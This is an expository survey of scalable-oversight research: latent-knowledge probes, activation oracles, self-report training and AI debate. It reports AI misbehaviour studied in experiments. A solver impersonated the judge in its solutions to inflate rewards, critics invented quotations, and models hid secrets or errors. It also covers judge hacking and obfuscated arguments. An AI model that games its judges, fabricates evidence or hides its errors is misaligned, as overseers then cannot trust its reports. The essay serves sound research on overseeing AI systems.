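In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), the experimenters made sure the model had the knowledge they were looking for. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks to make 96 "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when the name is Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

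The experimenters then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only Alice's easiest questions, and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probe recovered 75 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, the same kind of ratio that Burns and colleagues used for weak supervision. Untruthful performance, the floor, had an AUROC of 0.53, and truthful performance, the ceiling, had 0.87, so the probe reached about 0.79. When difficulty didn't change, it recovered 89 per cent. On two of the tasks, the floor and ceiling were too close together for the ratio to mean much. On the others, the best probe recovered between 40 per cent (science questions) and 92 per cent (judging a text's sentiment) on hard questions.

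So the models' middle layers often represented the right answer even when the output was wrong. A separate detector, trained only on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It could warn a grader that something was unusual, but it would not reveal the correct answer.

A real grader could plausibly label easy questions, as Mallen and colleagues did. But the researchers also knew that the model had learned the right answers to hard questions, because they had trained it on those answers, and they knew which prompts would make it err. Their setup also avoids the worst case that Christiano and colleagues describe. Bob gets easy sums wrong too, so a probe that tracked his opinion would fail on the training questions. A human grader may be wrong only about hard questions, in which case a probe that tracked the grader's opinion would answer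 the training questions correctly.

### Asking a second model about the activations

A linear probe answers one fixed question about a model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. The oracle is a copy of the original model with further training. Its prompt contains placeholders followed by a question, and the experimenters add the activations they want to examine to the oracle's own activations at those placeholders. Its training set of about a million examples included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and tasks that involved predicting the text before or after the activations.

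The oracle was tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. Methods that only prompt the model remained competitive, and the oracle matched or beat the best of them on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

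The experimenters planted the secrets themselves, so they could mark every answer. For each task they also wrote two versions of the question and used separate examples with known answers to pick the better one. An auditor of an ordinary model would not have these known answers. At 21 per cent accuracy, most of the oracle's guesses are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when it has little to go on, because they did not train it to express uncertainty.

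A correct answer may also reveal less than it seems to. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that alone. A grader could do the same by reading the transcript. This can't explain the secret-word results, because the word never appeared in the text, but it makes other tests hard to interpret. The paper proposes better training data and using activations from several layers at once, but predicts that these changes will only partly solve the problems.

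### Confessions and reports on behaviour

A developer could also train the model to admit what it did. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to confess to misbehaviour, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) groups their work with other attempts to reward honest reporting. If the software installer loses points whenever it admits to hiding an error, training will teach it to stay silent, so a developer would have to score the confession separately and only for accuracy.

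To score a confession, someone still has to know whether it is accurate. If the grader sees only the log, a false claim that nothing went wrong scores as well as a true one. The developer could train on runs with known failures, but an agent that confesses only what the grader could discover would do equally well on those runs, which is the same problem the evaluation simulator poses. A model may also misdescribe its behaviour without any incentive to do so, because it lacks accurate information about itself.

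The 2026 paper addresses this last problem by training a separate *observer* role within the same model. The assistant talks to the user as usual, while the observer answers questions about what the assistant has done or would do. In some training examples, the assistant received a secret instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to infer it from the reply. In others, the observer had to predict the assistant's response to a prompt. In a second stage, the observer also predicted how the response would change if the prompt changed. The experimenters checked these predictions by running the assistant.

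The observer, trained on the Qwen3.6-27B model, was tested on behaviour it had not seen in training, including sycophancy, lies and cheating on coding tasks.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ask the assistant | 0.776 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| A more capable model reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| General honesty training, then ask the assistant | 0.864 |
| Observer's training, given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
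| Separate observer | 0.907 |

The observer's advantage seems to depend on sharing the assistant's weights. Two larger models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647. Adding an honesty instruction raised the score of general honesty training to 0.884, so the observer's lead over the best alternative is modest. The test of cheating on coding tasks had only 40 examples, and the assistant had not been trained to evade the observer. If developers penalised the assistant for what the observer reported, they might create the same pressure that OpenAI tries to avoid by not scoring written reasoning.

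Other work looks for knowledge that a model doesn't normally reveal about itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternative persona inside the model instead of an external decoder. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examines whether an auditor can learn more from self-reports than from the training data. It tested models that had learned broad misbehaviour from narrow examples. Some of their reports described a general habit of giving false information, while others only repeated a particular falsehood, such as the claim that the moon is made of cheese.

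Real developers would have most of the ground truth used to train the observer, because they can run their own model as often as they like. For example, they could check whether the software installer would still hide its errors if the log were longer. But running the assistant again doesn't reveal whether a program it calls sound has a flaw that no engineer can find. The observer's training rewards accurate answers about the assistant's behaviour, so any improvement on questions about the program itself would have to come from generalisation.

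## Letting systems argue before a less informed judge

When a grader can't check what a system reports, a second system with a reason to find fault may help. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which one won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems to give answers they could defend against an equally capable opponent.

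### The debate game

In the simplest version, both systems see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training rewards each system for winning, so one can gain only at the other's expense. After training, developers can use the answers without holding the debates.

Suppose two systems disagree about whether the software installer got CUDA working. One says it did. The other says it didn't and points to line 2,140 of the full record, where a command discards its error messages. If the first system replies that a later command reinstalled CUDA, the judge can settle the disagreement by looking at that command, without reading the thousands of lines in the full record.

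The method rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". As a simplified model, suppose a liar beats a truthful opponent with probability $w$, while two liars, or two truthful systems, each win half the time. Against a truthful opponent, a system wins with probability $w$ if it lies and 1/2 if it tells the truth. Against a liar, it wins with probability 1/2 if it lies and $1-w$ if it tells the truth. Telling the truth is therefore the better choice against either opponent if $w$ is below 1/2, and lying is the better choice if $w$ is above 1/2.

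The judge therefore doesn't have to be very reliable. Even $w = 0.45$ favours honesty, though only slightly. But $w$ can change during training, because a debater can learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors (*judge hacking*), just as a policy can learn to exploit those of an automatic verifier.

### Sandwiching and consultancy

To test debate, researchers need questions that the judge can't answer but whose answers the experimenters can check. *Sandwiching*, which builds on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, meets this need by placing an AI system between non-experts and experts. The non-experts answer questions with the system's help, and the experimenters use the experts' answers only to score the results. If the non-experts can match the experts, the method has let them supervise a system that knows more than they do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments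 Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, caution that every such experiment is an imperfect stand-in because today's systems differ from the future ones researchers most want to supervise.

The usual baseline is *consultancy*, where a single system argues for one assigned answer and the judge may question the system. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, treats consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant has an accuracy of 50 per cent.

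This baseline may be too easy to beat, because a real system isn't usually told to defend an answer it would not have chosen. In *open consultancy*, the system chooses its own answer. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, a judge who always accepts its answer will also be right 80 per cent of the time, and debate has to improve on that figure.

### Hidden texts and weaker judges

In many early experiments, the judge had to answer a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without reading it, while the debaters had read it and could quote from it. The experimenters verified the quotations, so the judge knew they were real. Experiments in 2022 with only one or two turns of debate found no significant improvement in accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, held longer debates in which the judge could ask questions, and found that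 human debaters helped judges more than consultants did. They also dropped Irving and colleagues' rule that a judge must vote against any debater caught lying. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models helped weaker judges in the same kind of task.

In another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and others, the judge was at a disadvantage mostly because it was a weaker model. On the mathematics, coding, logic and image tasks, which had no hidden text, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

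A hidden text makes debate more useful because the judge lacks facts that a debater can supply. If one debater leaves out an inconvenient paragraph, the other can quote it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A weaker judge who already has all the material needs help with reasoning instead, and a certified quotation can't settle whether a step in a proof is valid. Hidden-text experiments therefore mainly test whether debate can make up for what the judge can't see, while experiments with weaker judges test whether it can make up for a gap in ability.

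Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) support this reading in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They point out that debate's advantage in the story experiments shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than assessing it better.

### People who start with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct judges' existing beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose the statement they believed, read the exchange and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

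The experiments produced 507 human judgements across five conditions. Carro and colleagues obtained the last two rows below by combining judgements they had already collected.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
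| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Only the gains in the plain debate condition and the two voting rows were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Weighted voting counts confident judges more heavily, so one judge who is 90 per cent confident outvotes two who are each 40 per cent confident. It probably helped because confident judgements were more often correct. Across the plain debate and discussion conditions, 61.3 per cent of all judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 75.0 per cent of the judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which made up 27.6 per cent of the total. Discussion after the debate added almost nothing.

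The 16-point gain from debate is less secure than it looks. The debate group started well below 50 per cent, so its members would on average have moved back towards 50 just by guessing again. The consultancy group had no such room to improve. The percentages also match an increase from 38 to 53 correct judges out of 92, and with so few judges, 57.6 per cent is within the margin of error of the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The result is better evidence that debate improved on a poor start than that it made people reliable judges.

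### Model judges who already know the answer

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fall from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent could be due to chance, but Gemma-3-4B's fall from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent probably is not. Three other proprietary models showed no significant change.

These models already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from the debates. The experimenters also instructed judges to hold true or false general beliefs, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50 per cent. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o to 60.9 per cent, but didn't help Claude Sonnet 4. The experimenters had told each judge to stay in character and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough, so some judges may have been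 unmoved because they were following instructions.

Panels of judges did better when their members differed. After discussing a debate, seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate, while panels of seven drawn from several models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent accuracy. Members of the mixed panels also had different personas, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

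### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict when debate will help. In their version, a strong model proposes an answer, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model from the same developer then decides whether the answer is right. Because the critic can agree, this setup is less adversarial than Irving and colleagues' game.

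They concluded that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. On code and logic tasks, three of five pairs of models met both conditions and improved. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic's objections to read. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, the smaller gpt-oss model had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent without a critic and 16 to 31 per cent with one.

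An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics. It reports scores as *macro-F1*, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8 per cent of answers are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8 per cent but a macro-F1 of 0.38.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
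|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
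| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight pairings as successes for debate over consultancy. But in mathematics, judges did worse with consultancy than when they saw only the answer, so outperforming consultancy there is weak evidence for debate. Compared with showing judges only the answer, debate clearly helped in only four pairings, and the gpt-oss gain in mathematics disappears. Wherever debate helped, a single critique worked about as well and would take less computation to label answers.

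A reader of the update objected that a judge can raise its macro-F1 just by giving more balanced verdicts. When half the answers are right, a judge who approves at random half the time scores 0.50, while one who approves at random 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.40, though neither distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points for the three pairs that had improved in the original paper, but for the larger Qwen pair on code the accuracy gain was about half the macro-F1 gain.

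Their judges may also depend on the critic more than the rates of checking suggest. The larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right about a program and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which accounts for some of the drop, but the update suggests that the judge may largely be accepting the critic's verdicts without scrutiny.

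### Training debaters

These experiments mostly used debaters that had not been trained to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate copies of themselves, a method called *self-play*. They reported that judges became more accurate on two-answer questions about stories, whereas earlier attempts at training had not significantly increased accuracy.

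Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward instead of a person. They trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so six votes earned 0.75. In debate, the same model also played a critic who read the solution and tried to convince the judge it was wrong. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. They used the true answers only to measure the results.

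In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's explanations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed about the same for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

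| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers. The gain was small, at two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, since a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training. Some of that stability may come from slower learning, because debate training used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the solver. But the higher peak and the fact that both players seemed to have stopped improving well before the end suggest that slower learning isn't the whole explanation.

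In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they could also keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. One version of the prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but the critic learned to find fault with them anyway because its reward depended on the solver losing.

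Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply raised the judge's accuracy almost to the level of debates with the normal judge. But the solver also became aggressive, using capital letters and making accusations, so the higher accuracy does not show that the arguments improved.

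Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the proposer's answers improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They suggest that the tasks may explain why their own results differ. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems and judge most of the solutions when training began, so it had less to learn about mathematics. Both experiments are consistent with the idea that a debater learns to hack the judge unless the rules make that difficult, and Kenton and colleagues call this the default outcome with current models.

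### Does persuasion favour the truth?

Debate depends on skilful argument helping the better answer more than the worse one. Khan and colleagues found that selecting more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but their debaters were arguing about a text they could quote. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues in which model-written explanations helped people check facts faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Greater persuasive skill seems to help when the judge can check the debaters' claims, and to be more dangerous when the judge mostly has to trust them.

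Carro and colleagues found hints that errors can spread more easily than corrections. In panels of three copies of the same model, outnumbered judges with the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7 per cent of the time. This difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for confidence, and mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. The difference may also reflect how firmly the instructions fixed the false beliefs.

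Their debaters had to argue for whichever statement the experimenters assigned. A trained system could choose its own claims, including false ones that its judge is especially likely to believe, so the judge's accuracy on assigned claims may not carry over.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to remove the incentive to persuade. Two models that disagree look for the specific point on which they differ, and either may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, a weaker judge was right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 49.2 per cent after an ordinary debate. The debate score is no better than chance, because one of the two initial answers is right in the cases they consider. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. If both models settle on the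 same wrong answer, neither will challenge it, so the method does little to protect a judge from systems that have learned to mislead.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate can fail even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose a debater defends a false claim with a 100-step argument in which one step is wrong. Its opponent knows the claim is false, so it knows that a step must be wrong, but it can't work out which. If it picks a step at random, it has only a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the flaw. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others encountered this problem, called an *obfuscated argument*, in human debates about physics puzzles.

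The judge has no good rule for such cases. Treating an unrefuted argument as proof lets the liar win. If the judge instead rejects every argument that the opponent doubts, correct arguments of 100 steps lose too, because the judge can't tell them from flawed ones.

The theory behind debate originally avoided this by assuming that the honest side had enormous computing power. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions Irving and colleagues' analogy between debate and PSPACE, a class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly only after an extremely long time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the original framework as assuming an honest strategy that could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. For a problem of size 50, that could mean $2^{50}$ steps, or about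 a quadrillion. The paper presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, such as $50^2 = 2{,}500$, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But the honest side must still be able to find the flaw within that number of steps.

*Prover-estimator debate*, from a 2025 paper by the same researchers, addresses that difficulty. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to say which is false. The prover then picks one of these claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a claim the judge can decide.

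In the 100-step example, the estimator could give every step a probability of 99 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. The prover could insist that one step is certain, but this would hardly change that figure. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw as long as the prover can't find a step whose probability is badly wrong.

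The guarantee depends on a *stability* assumption, which is that every true claim the honest prover needs to defend has an argument whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A valid proof in which all 100 steps are essential would also come out at 37 per cent. A claim supported by several separate lines of evidence is more likely to meet the condition, because an error in one matters less. The judge must also decide the smallest claims correctly, and the estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's.

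Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game on long texts with checkable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but present the outcome as a study of misaligned incentives. Most of the other experiments provide little evidence about obfuscation. Carro and colleagues' questions, for example, were difficult because people lacked specialist knowledge, not because the answers required long chains of reasoning.

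### Accepting a claim only after checks

Zhang and colleagues have a person question a single model. The person accepts the model's claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or time runs out. A persuasive explanation may suggest what to check next, but doesn't count as evidence.

Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. In the simplest case, suppose a false claim passes any one check with probability at most $q$, including the chance of human error, and a true claim passes with probability at least $a$. After $k$ checks,

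$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{false}) \le q^k, \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{true}) \ge a^k$$

More checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim but increase the risk of rejecting a true one. The bounds hold even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions, provided that each check remains as likely to expose a false claim whatever was said before it.

Some tasks have very efficient checks. If a model gives the product of two large matrices, a randomised test called Freivalds' algorithm detects a wrong answer at least half the time, with much less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such tests. If the person and the model handle each test correctly 99 per cent of the time, a correct product has about a 95 per cent chance of passing all five.

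Zhang and colleagues also give the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has 100 requirements and violates only one, a randomly chosen check has a 1 per cent chance of finding the problem. The organiser would need 299 such checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5 per cent, so checking all 100 requirements once would be better. The same problem arises with an argument that has one bad step in 100. Checking at random saves work only when a false claim fails many of the possible checks.

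People also have to be able to carry out the checks. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' own simulations used a second language model instead of a person, so they can't show how often a human reviewer would make mistakes. Answers that the second model accepted without asking for changes were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

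A good check for the software installer is to run a short CUDA program, which fails if the installation failed, whatever the log shows. The regulator has no such check for the surgeon's treated patients, because nobody can observe what would have happened to them without the operation, though a debate might still produce a better estimate of what would have happened.
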